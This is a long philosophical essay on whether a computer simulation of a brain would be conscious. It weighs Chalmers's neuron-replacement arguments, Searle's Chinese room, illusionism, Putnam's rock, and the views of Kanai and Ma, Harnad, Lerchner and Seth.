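An exchange about the weather under dfranke's post shows how little words reveal about feelings. dfranke claimed to know from experience that no computer chip was producing their feelings. On a scorching day, dfranke feels hot, goes back indoors and can explain why. With a chip's feelings, dfranke argued, they might feel purple instead and be unable to explain going indoors. Commenters answered that someone who had always felt purple in the heat would call that feeling "hot" and find nothing odd about it. They were right, but a simulated person who felt nothing at all on scorching days would also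 call those days "hot".

Chalmers does not try to derive experience from meaning. He can assume that most people in the film have experiences, because they have biological brains, and he stays neutral about Agent Smith, who is only a program. His argument about physics also requires the simulation to be connected in the right way to somebody's experiences. He calls one to which nobody is connected "simply a simulation". So if a simulated ocean's only swimmer is part of the program, Chalmers's argument makes the ocean real for someone only if the swimmer already has experiences.

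On Chalmers's account, the swimmer's word "pain" can't refer to simulated pain in the way that "ocean" refers to the simulated ocean. He thinks that some words, among them "friend", "action" and "experience", keep the same meaning in every environment. The swimmer who says "I am having an experience" is therefore right only if the swimmer is having one in *our* sense of the word. Even if the meaning of "pain" did shift, "I am in pain" would be true because certain numbers had changed, and we still wouldn't know whether the swimmer felt pain in our sense.

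### When seeming is being

Pain may offer a more direct argument. Chris could say that the hurricane only seemed wet, just as an oasis can seem to be there when it isn't, but it is much harder to say that a pain only seems to hurt.

Searle defended a principle of this kind against Dennett. He asked readers to pinch their forearm and notice the small pain. People can be wrong about many aspects of such a pain, including its location. Common sense says it is in the arm, which Searle thinks neurobiology has refuted. But he argued that nobody can be wrong about whether they are conscious, because in this case "the appearance is the reality". If it consciously seems to someone that they are conscious, then they already are.

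This principle suggests an argument about the simulated person who stubs a toe:

1. If something seems painful to someone, that person is in pain.
2. The stubbed toe seems painful to the simulated person.
3. So the simulated person is in pain.

Searle would reject the conclusion because he denies that running a program is enough for a mind. He can still keep his principle, which concerns how things *consciously* seem.

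The word "seem" also has a weaker use. Drivers say that it seems to the satnav that the car is in the river, meaning only that the device has stored the wrong position. An accurate simulation of a brain would contain states that function as judgments that the toe hurts, so the toe would certainly seem painful in this weaker sense. But nobody has given a reason to believe line 1 in that sense. If "seems" means that it feels that way to someone, line 1 is very plausible, but line 2 then assumes that the simulated person has feelings.

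Searle's experiment with the forearm has the same limit. It works for readers because each feels the pinch. Programmers can apply a simulated pinch to a simulated arm, and the simulated person will say "ouch", as both sides expect. If the simulated person is conscious, the pinch will convince them just as it convinces Searle's readers, and they may find the programmers' doubts absurd. The insider would then have evidence that outsiders lack, but only an insider with experiences could have it.

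### If the feeling is an illusion

Some philosophers reject the principle that appearance is reality, even for pain. Illusionism is the view that conscious experience, as people usually conceive of it, is an illusion. Dennett, its best-known defender, told Searle that consciousness would remain a mystery until someone found a "dead obvious intuition" and showed it to be false. His candidate was the conviction that there is a feeling of pain itself, which a pinch causes and which then causes people to react.

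The philosopher Galen Strawson attacked this position in a 2018 essay, "The Consciousness Deniers". If Dennett was right, Strawson wrote, nobody had ever really suffered, in spite of torture, famine and disease. Dennett replied that consciousness exists but isn't what most people think it is. People who reflect on their experience come to believe that they are directly acquainted with special inner properties, or qualia, and in his view this belief is a philosopher's illusion. He compared them to an audience that has watched a magician saw a lady in half. The audience should rule out every mundane explanation before it considers real magic. Dennett also argued that undergoing something doesn't reveal its nature. Cancer patients know how their illness seems to them, but that doesn't make them authorities on what cancer is.

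Strawson's answer resembles Searle's. He argues that anyone who seems to have qualia already has them, so the supposed illusion would itself involve qualia. According to Strawson, Dennett once accepted that people really do seem to have qualia, and escaped this objection only by deciding in 2007 that there are "no real seemings" either. On the later view, people merely *judge* that they have qualia. The judgements exist but the qualia do not, just as John Updike's novels about Rabbit Angstrom exist but Rabbit does not, even though he can strike a reader as a real person.

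The later view is consistent, and Strawson's objection does not refute it, because making a false judgement does not in itself involve feeling anything. But the view is very hard to believe when one pinches one's arm and seems to feel pain.

Illusionism would greatly affect whether a simulated person can suffer. Strawson quotes Dennett's claim that organisms that behave exactly alike must be psychologically exactly alike. On this view, a simulated person who made all the judgements we make about a stubbed toe, and reacted as we do, would suffer in the only sense in which anyone does. This follows from Dennett's theory of what consciousness is, a form of functionalism, rather than from how things seem inside the simulation. He cannot use line 1, because he denies that anyone is immune to error about their own experience.

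If Strawson is right, line 1 still holds, but line 2 is true only if the simulated person already has feelings. So neither philosopher's view lets anyone prove from appearances that a simulated person feels pain. The argument about the word "ocean" has a similar gap, since it requires a speaker who means something, and Chalmers's version requires a speaker who has experiences. Someone who thinks there is nobody in the simulation can therefore accept everything Chalmers and Searle say about people inside one.

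## The case that a simulated brain would be conscious

The best reasons for thinking that a simulated brain would be conscious start with a biological brain, which everyone agrees can be conscious. The question is then which step between that brain and a computer simulation of it could eliminate experience.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) begins by supposing what he wants to refute. A robot has silicon chips where a certain person has neurons. The chips affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do, so the robot behaves just like the person, but it feels nothing. Chalmers then describes a series of brains that leads from the person to the robot:

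1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Converters on the chip turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the results back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use.
2. They replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can communicate directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them.
3. They keep going. Biochemistry survives only outside the growing patch of silicon and at its edge.
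4. After the last replacement, the person's brain is a copy of the robot's.

Suppose the person is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Because the pattern of cause and effect never changes, the person says the same things about the uniforms and the headache at every stage. They have vivid experiences at the start and, by supposition, none at the end, so the experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.

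If the experiences vanish suddenly, swapping a single neuron turns off a whole field of experience, and swapping it back turns it on again. Chalmers thinks this would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any other. It would also be arbitrary whether the change came when a quarter of the brain had been replaced or half. And if the surgeons replaced the crucial neuron bit by bit, swapping a few molecules would be enough to turn off the whole field.

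If the experiences fade, someone must be halfway along, and Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red. He hears the crowd's roar as a distant rumble and feels his headache as the mildest twinge. Yet he admires the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He is conscious and reasons as well as he ever did, but he is wrong about nearly everything he feels.

Chalmers admits that real people can be badly wrong about their experiences. Some patients who have gone blind insist they can see. Unlike Joe, though, these patients have impaired reasoning. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, whereas Joe can still tell apart all the shades he claims to see. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experiences probably don't fade at all, and that the robot at the end of the series is conscious.

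Chalmers allows that experience could diminish by degrees, but he objects to what the halfway stages would be like. His argument may resemble the old puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, but it does not assume that small steps can never add up to a large change.

Chalmers is less convincing when he dismisses sudden vanishing. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024), in an abstract on PhilArchive, warn against assuming that only abrupt changes in the parts can cause abrupt changes in whatever depends on them. A bridge, for instance, can carry one lorry after another and then collapse under the next, which weighs no more than the others. Chalmers replies in a footnote that even in such systems the underlying dependence is continuous, so there will be intermediate cases. That seems right, but there may be so few of them that replacing one whole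 neuron would take the patient from vivid experience to none. Surgeons would then have to work inside that neuron to produce a Joe.

Chalmers considers his next argument more powerful. He supposes that the person sees red when looking at an apple, that the silicon copy sees blue, and that the replacement takes place in ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue, so somewhere in the series two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts. Surgeons then install the silicon version of that tenth in the first of these two brains as a backup, with a switch between it and the original. Each flip changes the colour the person sees. But the brain's organisation stays the same, so the person never remarks on the change, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers finds this extremely hard to believe. The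 argument also works if the silicon copy sees nothing, because the experience would then flicker between vivid and dull.

So far the replacements are chips, each with its own place in the head, but a simulated brain is a program. Chalmers extends the argument to programs by replacing the neurons with tiny people. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one of them does all the work. He argues that if the original causal organisation survives among the marks on paper, the system still has experiences, though the worker does not share them. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reaches programs more directly, by replacing neurons with software simulations of them. Its patient advocates integrated information theory, which implies that the patient's consciousness will fade, yet the patient keeps insisting on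 being conscious.

Chalmers offers all this as a reason to find his view plausible, not as proof. Mogensen notes another limit in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers's principle is that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences. As Chalmers accepts, this could be true even if only neurons, glia and the like can support that organisation. If no chip could do a neuron's job, there would be no silicon copy for the principle to apply to.

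### Would the patient notice?

Searle had imagined a different ending for the surgery. As the silicon spreads, the patient's experience shrinks, and the patient knows this but cannot say so. When doctors hold up a red object and ask what it is, the patient wants to cry out, "I'm going totally blind", but hears their own voice reporting a red object.

Chalmers answers that no part of the brain can account for the patient's horror. Without the surgery, the patient would have been thinking about basketball, and the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done then. Searle surely doesn't believe that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. If the thoughts occur anyway, the same organisation produces thoughts about basketball in neurons and panic in silicon, so a very odd law of nature must connect beliefs to materials.

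Chalmers and Searle debated this again in 'Consciousness and the Philosophers' (1997), in The New York Review of Books. Chalmers argued that if organisation did not determine experience, people could undergo massive changes in experience that they could never notice. Searle replied that "notice" here refers only to what the organisation makes a person do, such as saying "that's odd". In his view, the argument therefore assumes what it was supposed to prove, that a change in conscious noticing must show up in the organisation.

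Searle also mentioned patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can leave people fully conscious but unable to move. He argued that because they behave like unconscious people, they have the same functional organisation but differ in consciousness. This is a mistake because, as Chalmers pointed out in a further reply, a great deal happens in these patients' heads that does not happen in unconscious people's, so their functional organisation is different.

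Searle has a better point about "notice" than Chalmers allowed. Chalmers had argued against the trapped patient, and Searle's letter did not answer that argument. But ruling out the trapped patient still leaves Joe, who notices nothing because he is wrong. Harnad objects in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) that a feeling, unlike a movement, is invisible to everyone except the person who has it. No change in feeling, however large, could make a detectable difference once Chalmers has stipulated that the two brains function identically. The example therefore guarantees that there will be no reaction, so the lack of one is not evidence about the feeling.

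Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real difference in experience if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same before and after the switch. People's reports about their own experience may be fairly reliable in ordinary life, but nobody has tested them in brains that are half silicon. Anyone who distrusts the robot when it says it sees red has little reason to trust Joe, who says so for the same functional reasons.

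Performing the surgery would do little to settle the question. Chalmers predicts that he would report a constant shade of red however often someone flipped the switch, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But Searle expects the same report. The replacement argument makes it harder to deny that the silicon brain is conscious, because anyone who denies it has to accept either that a person like Joe could exist or that experience could vanish suddenly. The strength of the argument depends on how wrong a rational person can be about their own experience.

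### Where would the reports come from?

Both sides agree about what the patient would say, so it may be more useful to ask why the patient would say it. A perfectly simulated person would also describe headaches, sunsets and the smell of junk food in detail. If that person had no experiences, something else would have to explain the descriptions.

*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) describes a version of this argument: a simulation functionally equivalent to a brain would claim to be conscious, and there would be no reason to think it was lying. The paper presents the argument as quite convincing but describes a way it could fail. Experiences might mirror the brain's electrical signals but be physically distinct from them. The signals could then occur, and produce all the usual words, without the experiences.

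That way out is unattractive if it makes experience an epiphenomenon, which is a by-product with no effects of its own. People would then never say "my head hurts" because their heads hurt. Commenters on *We are not living in a simulation* accused dfranke of being committed to this view by the post's own design for an artificial human:

1. Write a program that correctly simulates the synaptic activity in a human brain, and run it on an ordinary, very fast computer.
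2. Arrange millions of tiny spark plugs in the shape of a brain, one for each dendrite (a branch through which a neuron receives signals).
3. Connect the computer to the plugs with a cable, and fire them in the order in which the program predicts that the synapses would fire.

dfranke suspected that the real requirements would be more demanding, but used the design to illustrate a claim. The array of plugs would have human-like experiences, and the computer alone, merely working out which plugs should fire, would not.

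The objection was that signals run along the cable in only one direction. If someone unplugs the array, the program runs exactly as before and the simulated person describes their sensations in the same words, so the experiences in the plugs have no influence on those words. One commenter asked how the descriptions could then be accurate, since a machine would be extremely unlikely to describe experiences so well by chance. Another called it "a bit magical" that someone with no experiences could describe them perfectly.

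dfranke answered that a simulator can predict an effect without producing it. Nobody has to let go of a ball to know that it will fall. In the same way, the program can work out what a spark would have done in a living brain, including what the person would have said about the resulting sensation, and continue from there. The commenter replied that if the prediction is enough, the actual spark isn't important. dfranke asked why the same reasoning wouldn't make an actual planet unimportant to gravity.

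Someone else in the thread offered a reason. A simulated planet pulls on things inside the simulation, but engineers would need a real mass to pull on people outside it in the same way. If a simulated philosopher writes a paper about experience, however, anyone can copy it out of the computer, and it will affect its readers as a biological philosopher's paper would. The commenter thought experiences in the simulation would explain how such a paper came to exist.

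dfranke's answer also explains why a simulated brain's reports would be accurate. A weather program predicts rain correctly because it represents the causes of rain, and a brain program would produce the right reports because it represented their causes. Suppose that pain is a physical process in the brain that makes people complain. The program would contain numbers that represent this process and lead to a simulated complaint, whether or not the program felt pain. The accuracy of the reports would then be no coincidence, and pain could still have real effects in biological brains, so dfranke doesn't have to treat experience as an epiphenomenon.

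Suppose, however, that programmers copied nobody's brain and instead simulated the evolution of a new species from its simplest ancestors. If its members eventually wrote books about the mystery of consciousness, dfranke would have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that none of the writers had ever been conscious. Simulated neurons would completely explain their books, and real neurons might explain ours in the same way. Experience could then help explain our books only if it was part of what our neurons do. The books are consistent with both dfranke's view that experience is the physical part, which the program lacks, and the functionalist view that it is the pattern, which the program shares.

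### Which level of description matters

The spark plugs raise the question of what a simulation leaves out. Chandaria and colleagues approach it using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing systems that process information. The top level is what the system does, such as putting names in alphabetical order. The middle level is the steps it follows to do this, and the bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

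Each higher level leaves out details that distinguish systems at the level below, much as a thermometer reading leaves out the positions of individual molecules in a gas. A system's machinery determines the steps it carries out, and those steps determine what it does, but not the other way round. Chandaria and colleagues define the "critical level" for consciousness as the coarsest description that still includes everything experience depends on. A higher-level description would treat a conscious system and an unconscious one as the same, and a lower-level one would include details that make no difference to experience.

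A simulation preserves only what depends on the steps, so a simulated brain would be conscious if the critical level is the steps or what the system does, but not if it is the machinery. Both sides should be able to accept this conditional, and Seth, a sceptic, co-wrote the paper.

One sentence in the paper goes much further, concluding that a simulated mind is a real mind "because consciousness is the algorithmic processing of information". The paper assumes this premise without arguing for it. The sentence comes from a passage about what would follow *if* computational functionalism were correct, and the paper's summary repeats the point with an explicit "if". Quoting the sentence by itself would present the premise as a finding. The paper concludes that Searle's comparison with storms proves nothing either way.

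Different machines can carry out the same steps, but the paper warns that this does not show that every material could support a mind. Because sceptics disagree about which physical facts matter, the paper divides Marr's bottom level into three: a system's causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's dealings with its environment. To show how much depends on the choice of level, it builds a statistical model and applies it to current language models. Under different assumptions, the model's credence that these systems are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The paper stresses that this range measures sensitivity to assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability.

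Even someone who accepts that the steps are what matters needs a way to tell which steps a physical system is really carrying out.

### Kanai and Ma's four relations

Kanai and Ma think the debate has run together four ways in which one system can be related to another. One is external simulation, which depends on an observer's interpretation, and another is implementation, which has to hold for every input. The other two are stricter:

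- **Intrinsic realisation.** The system implements the computation, and the states that count are its own. If a description treats several physical states as one computational state, that grouping must make a difference to how the system behaves when something disturbs it.
- **Duplication.** The system also reproduces the relevant physical constitution of the original. A duplicate of a brain would have the brain's biology.

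They argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation. External simulation is not enough, and duplication is more than anyone needs.

Matching a brain's inputs and outputs would not be enough either. Kanai and Ma show this with a small device that stores two bits, *x* and *y*, and receives an input bit, *u*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of *u* and the old *x* is 1, and 0 otherwise. The device displays only *x*.

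If both bits start at 0 and the device receives a 1 followed by 0s, the display reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A complete lookup table will display the same sequence. But if an engineer opens the original device after the first step, when *y* is 1, and resets *y* to 0, the display will stay at 0 until another 1 comes in. Nobody can make the corresponding change to an ordinary lookup table, because no part of it has the function of *y*.

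Engineers could also "unfold" the device into a long circuit with separate parts for each step. Up to a fixed number of steps, this circuit gives the right outputs, and its parts correspond to *x* and *y* at each step. But no single part corresponds to *y* at every step. An engineer can hold *y* at 0 in the original device by clamping one component, but has to change a series of components to do the same in the unfolded circuit. Kanai and Ma conclude that the device and the unfolded circuit have different internal organisation. They leave open whether this difference matters to consciousness, as it would if consciousness requires lasting parts that feed back into one another.

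Their test therefore compares what would happen inside both systems after every relevant intervention, which for a brain includes stimulating or damaging a region. This is much stricter than testing the system through conversation, and it lets them answer an old objection.

### Could a rock run the same program?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary objects run every program of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because outside influences keep changing it slightly. We can divide this time into seven one-minute stages and compare the rock with a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. If we label the rock's odd-numbered stages "A" and its even-numbered stages "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as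 the machine does.

With other labels, the rock would go through the same sequence of states as a computer simulating a brain. So if running the right program is enough for consciousness, rocks seem to be conscious. Searle argued similarly in his exchange with Chalmers that everything has some functional organisation, and that any specific organisation exists only relative to an observer. Chalmers replied that everything has mass too, but the Sun's particular mass still explains its powerful gravity.

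A machine with three states shows what is wrong with the labels. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, borrows it from Alan Turing. A wheel clicks round once a second through positions A, B and C. A lever works a brake, and a lamp lights up whenever the wheel stops at C. Let the wheel run for six seconds with the brake off and record its positions. Then run it again from A, but put the brake on during the second second and release it during the fourth. The recording plays back the first run each time:

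| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, brake off | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Recording | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Wheel, brake on and then off | A | B | B | B | C | A |
| Recording, same use of the lever | A | B | C | A | B | C |

In the first run, nobody could tell the wheel from the recording. In the second run, the recording was wrong from the third second onwards. The recording also fails to match the wheel when someone intervenes. If someone pushes the wheel from B back to A with the brake off, the next click takes it to B, but if someone changes the recording's display from B to A, it still shows C next.

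Bishop replaces the rock with a counter that runs from 1 to 6. If we label 1 and 4 "A", 2 and 5 "B", and 3 and 6 "C", the counter matches the first run. To match the second, we would have to relabel 3 as "B". No single set of labels works for both, because the brake doesn't affect the counter. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* also objects that such a mapping only lists the steps of a computation. Whoever wrote the labels already had to know what the wheel would do.

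If the brake stops the counter too, the second run will show 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, which the original labels translate correctly as A, B, B, B, C, A. Within its range, this counter does implement the wheel's transitions, which is not surprising, because the wheel is little more than a counter with a brake. But nothing in the counter responds to 1 and 4 in the same way, so it seems to be implementation without intrinsic realisation. If engineers add a lamp that lights on every third count, 1 and 4 will lead to the same lights whatever anyone does with the brake, and the grouping will belong to the device and not only to our labels.

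Chalmers had used a similar test against Putnam, one that also covers transitions that don't occur on a particular run. But he conceded that the test is easy to pass for programs without inputs, because any object with a clock and a dial passes it. A dial here is anything that stays in whichever state someone puts it. Chalmers therefore thinks that programs without inputs are the wrong kind to consider in a theory of the mind.

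Bishop denies that unused transitions can matter to experience. He imagines a robot whose program gives it a vivid experience of a red square that stays in front of its camera. He then replaces the program's branches one at a time, each with a direct route to the state that in fact came next. The robot goes through the same series of states after every replacement, but by the end the series is fixed in advance and a counter could match it. If the robot's experience faded along the way, it would have faded because of the removal of transitions that never occurred. Bishop finds this as implausible as Chalmers finds the case of Joe.

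Chalmers objected that the final robot, unlike Joe, is insensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answered that a fault could also make a robot insensitive to its input. If the robot's image store got stuck on a red square, it would report red whatever was in front of it, but surely its experience of red would not disappear.

The stuck image store is a poor comparison because the rest of the program still responds to what is in the store. If someone changes the stored image to blue, the robot will report blue, but after Bishop's deletions it won't. Each deletion also removes a test of the stored colour that the robot carried out during the run, and on which its next state depended. If someone deleted only the instructions beyond the unused branches and kept the tests, it would be hard to believe that this affected the robot's experience. But a robot that still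 tests its input at every branch is much more than a counter, and no rock performs those tests.

Kanai and Ma draw a similar line. They exclude parts that are idle throughout the run, such as backup machinery that would have started only in other circumstances, and count only how the active parts would respond to a disturbance. In their two-bit device, the component that stores *y* is active at every step, and changing it would alter what comes next. This answers the objection that any system can be said to perform any computation, but it does not show that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

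### A conditional result

Kanai and Ma's main theorem shows what would follow if it were. Let *B* be a biological brain and *M* a machine. Let *K*(*B*) and *K*(*M*) be their intrinsic organisation, and *Q* a property related to consciousness, such as being in pain.

1. Whether a system has *Q* depends only on its intrinsic organisation.
2. *K*(*M*) has the same structure as *K*(*B*).
3. So *M* has *Q* if and only if *B* does.

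The proof is a few lines long, and Kanai and Ma say it has no hidden steps. Line 1 is an assumption, and nearly all the difficulty in line 2 is in defining "the same structure". Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must reject one of these lines.

They suggest that biological naturalists can do this by naming a biological feature that the simulation lacks. If metabolism is essential, the machine has to reproduce it, and a simulation without it fails. But programmers could add simulated metabolism that responds to interventions as real metabolism does. Biological naturalists who think that only actual metabolism will do should reject line 1 instead, because their view implies that experience depends on more than organisation. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have refuted this position.

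They also do not claim that every brain simulation is conscious, or that any existing computer has the necessary organisation. Films of brains, static maps of neural connections and ordinary lookup tables do not meet their conditions. The result does not imply that people would survive having their minds copied into a computer. If two machines had the same organisation, there would be two conscious processes, just as two similar brains belong to two people.

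Those who accept line 1 still face a practical obstacle, because a machine could match a brain's organisation at one level of detail and not at others. Kanai and Ma's conditions require a level that reflects real divisions in the system, but several levels may do that. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing among them, but Kanai and Ma do not have one yet. They expect experiments guided by theories of consciousness to help find the right level.

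## The case that a simulated brain would only model consciousness

People who think a simulated brain would feel nothing have to explain what it lacks. Searle said it lacks the causal powers of a real brain. Other sceptics have proposed that it lacks contact with the world through sensors, life, or a physical structure that ordinary computers don't have. If any of these proposals is right, consciousness is like wetness, which a simulation only models, rather than calculation, which a simulation actually performs.

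### The Chinese room and the powers of brains

Critics of the Chinese room replied that the man who matches the symbols is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and slips of paper, might understand Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

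Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992), in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, debated this version, with Searle himself as the man. Harnad set out its steps:

1. Suppose that anything that carries out the right program understands Chinese.
2. Searle memorises the program and carries it out.
3. Searle doesn't understand Chinese, and neither does anyone or anything else in him.
4. So we should reject the supposition in line 1.

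The same argument applies to feelings. If Searle worked through a program that simulated the brain of somebody with a toothache, he wouldn't feel the toothache. Chalmers would agree, as he does about his tiny worker, but he would add that the system as a whole had the toothache.

Searle argued that brains have causal powers that programs lack. A program is only a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and very different machines can follow the same rules. He thought brains produce understanding and feeling through their biology, much as mammary glands produce milk.

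Critics usually reply that Searle never says which powers these are. Biologists can describe how glands make milk, so we can easily check that a computer doesn't do it, but nobody can give a similar description of how brains produce pain. If "the causal powers of the brain" just means whatever in brains produces minds, functionalists can agree that brains have them. They will add that the powers come from the way neurons affect one another, and that a suitable computer would have them too.

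Searle left the details to neurobiology. That is reasonable in itself, since people knew that magnets attract iron long before anyone could explain why. But they could test whether a new material was magnetic by holding it near iron, and there is no such test for the power to produce feelings. Without a test for that power or a description of it, the main reason to think computers lack it is the Chinese room itself, so the argument depends on line 3.

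### Is a virtual mind a real mind?

The computer scientist Donald Perlis disputed line 3 in the symposium. Computers work in layers. The same electrical activity can be binary code at one level, a program in a language such as LISP at the next, and a conversation in English at a higher one. Computer scientists call the higher layers "virtual". The view that Searle was attacking treats a mind as another such layer. On this view, Searle's brain produces his mind, and when he carries out the program, his mind does the processing for a second mind that understands Chinese and that he is unaware of.

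Line 3 is the claim that the second mind doesn't exist. Perlis could find no argument for it and accused Searle of begging the question. He also compared Searle to someone who follows rules for handling dots on a screen and sending commands to a motor. The rules might amount to brilliant chess, even if the person didn't know there was a game.

Harnad answered that Searle had shown that a plausible view has an implausible consequence, that memorising meaningless symbols creates a second mind, but had never offered a proof. Normally nobody can look inside a machine to find out whether it understands anything, but Searle could take the machine's place and report that he understood nothing. After that, the only evidence for a second mind is that people can interpret the symbols as sensible Chinese. Harnad argued that being X is different from being interpretable as X, and that anyone who ignores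 the difference should also stop distinguishing real fires from simulated ones.

The charge of circularity is fair for half of line 3, because Searle can reliably report whether he understands Chinese, but not whether anyone else does. Still, this only weakens an argument against virtual minds. Perlis said that he wasn't arguing in favour of them, and Harnad was right that people who learn rules by heart don't normally acquire a second mind.

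Harnad's distinction is sound, but something can be interpretable as X and also be X. He accepted that a person doing sums by rote on paper runs the same program as a calculator using the same method. The sums come out right whether or not the person understands them. He refused to say the same about chess, because he thought a game of chess needs a player. Seth, another sceptic about conscious computers, accepts that computers play a version of chess.

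To stop people from reading too much into programs, Harnad suggested translating the symbols into a code that nobody knows. He proposed that people then give the symbols a meaning only if the symbols connect a machine with the objects they are supposed to be about. The encrypted symbols would look meaningless, but so would an encrypted recording of the signals in a living brain, and that wouldn't show that the brain's owner had no mind.

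Patrick Hayes, also a computer scientist, objected to line 2 instead. Each instruction in a computer puts the circuits into a state that causes the next change, without the computer reading the instruction or deciding to obey it. Searle, however, reads and understands his instructions, chooses to follow them, and can stop whenever he likes. Hayes concluded that Searle is only simulating a computer that runs the program, as programmers do when they trace their code with a pencil to find a mistake.

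Hayes proposed a test of whether the program is really running in Searle. While Searle works on an answer in Chinese, someone asks him in English how it's going. If he tells them to shut up because he is trying to keep track of the rules, the program isn't running. If it were, Hayes expected him to go into a kind of coma while something else took over his mouth and ears, and a second personality would then be the natural explanation.

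Harnad complained that this rules out Searle's testimony for as long as he is awake, and asked why it should matter whether a finger or a machine moves the beads on an abacus. The philosopher Ned Block thought that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way to become a mechanism that follows them. In his view, if Searle says "shut up" instead of following the rules, the implementation is faulty but still an implementation. Perlis added that users can interrupt a program on an ordinary computer, and nobody concludes that the program was never running.

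Block and Perlis have the stronger argument here. If implementing a program only requires that a system's states change as the program specifies for every input, a perfectly reliable Searle would implement it. Hayes wanted a purely physical account of how the machine works, because a theory meant to explain minds can't assume a mind from the start. That is a good rule for explanations, but it doesn't apply to Searle, who was offering a counterexample. Defenders of virtual minds have a better reply if they grant that Searle runs the program but deny that he would notice any resulting mind.

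### Would sensors make the difference?

In *Harnad responds*, Harnad challenged Michael Dyer's view that thinking belongs to a level of organisation that different machines can share. He noted that simulated fluids aren't liquid, simulated furnaces aren't hot, simulated planes don't fly, simulated electrons have no charge, and simulated cells aren't alive, and he asked why thought should be different.

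One answer is that outsiders can observe heat and flight but not thought. Harnad didn't think this helped, because nobody can observe quarks directly either, yet simulated matter doesn't contain real quarks. A better answer is that thought wouldn't be the only exception, because a simulated calculation is also a real calculation. Heat, charge and flight all fail Chalmers's test for organisational properties. That explains why simulations lack them, but it doesn't show whether thought would fail the test too.

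Harnad believed that machines could think. He would attribute a mind to any robot that could do everything people can do, including recognising and handling objects as well as holding a conversation. He called this standard the Total Turing Test. He argued that a computer's symbols have meaning only because people interpret them, but that a robot's symbols could be about things the robot itself sees and picks up. Searle's Chinese Room argument wouldn't work against such a robot, because manipulating symbols would be only part of what it did.

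Harnad also accepted that the robot would keep its mind if engineers put it in a virtual world, just as a pilot keeps hers in a flight simulator. Light from the screens would still strike its cameras. But if the robot is also virtual, there are no cameras or light, only symbols that people can interpret as a robot looking at things. Harnad compared what remains to the Cheshire cat's smile. He thought that only a real sensory surface, with real energy hitting it, could make a system more than an object of interpretation.

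It is hard to see why the surface should matter so much. Suppose engineers cover the robot's cameras and send its processors the same signals the cameras would have sent, so that nothing else inside the robot changes. If the robot stops having a mind when the light stops, it is hard to explain how people can be conscious while dreaming in a dark room. Harnad could answer that dreamers still have eyes, and that the capacity to deal with the world is what counts. But then a simulated brain would gain a mind when engineers connected it to a suitable robot body, and could presumably keep it when they covered the cameras, even though its internal activity might be the same as before the connection.

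Lerchner argues that even the connected robot would not have a mind. (Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that the paper does not present its findings as the company's views.) In a robot, sensors turn heat or light into voltages and then into numbers, a program processes them, and motors turn the results into movement. A weather model doesn't become an atmosphere when it receives live data from one, and Lerchner thinks the robot's program is likewise still a simulation, only with instruments attached.

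Lerchner bases the argument on the claim that computation requires a conscious observer, whom the paper calls a "mapmaker". In one example, a device steps through a series of voltages that represents a melody under one key for interpreting them and share prices under another. Nothing in the voltages favours either reading. On Lerchner's account, people must form concepts from their experiences before they can assign symbols to those concepts and compute with the symbols.

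The example shows that the voltages don't determine what the series is about, but computational functionalists don't need it to be about anything. They need the states to affect one another in a certain pattern, and that pattern is the same under both keys. Lerchner also argues that a mapmaker has to decide that 2.0 and 2.1 volts count as the same symbol. But in a working chip, the next transistor responds to both in practically the same way, whoever is looking. This is the kind of physical grouping that Kanai and Ma require.

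Lerchner also argues that any pain in the simulation would have no effects, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold and never because something hurts. But a neuron fires because charged particles cross its membrane, and a description of that process doesn't include pain either. Lerchner can reply that in a living brain the pain is part of the physical process. That may be true, but functionalists can say the same about the computer, and the argument gives no independent reason to accept the claim for the brain and reject it for the computer.

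### Consciousness and staying alive

Seth's reasons for doubt are mostly biological. He argues that computational functionalism is less plausible than its popularity suggests, and that consciousness probably depends on life. He doesn't claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible.

Computers are designed to keep software and hardware separate, so a programmer can ignore what the chips are doing. Brains evolved without any pressure to separate the two. Seth mentions nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes through cell membranes. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. He also cites evidence that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. If so, firing helps keep these neurons alive as well as sending signals.

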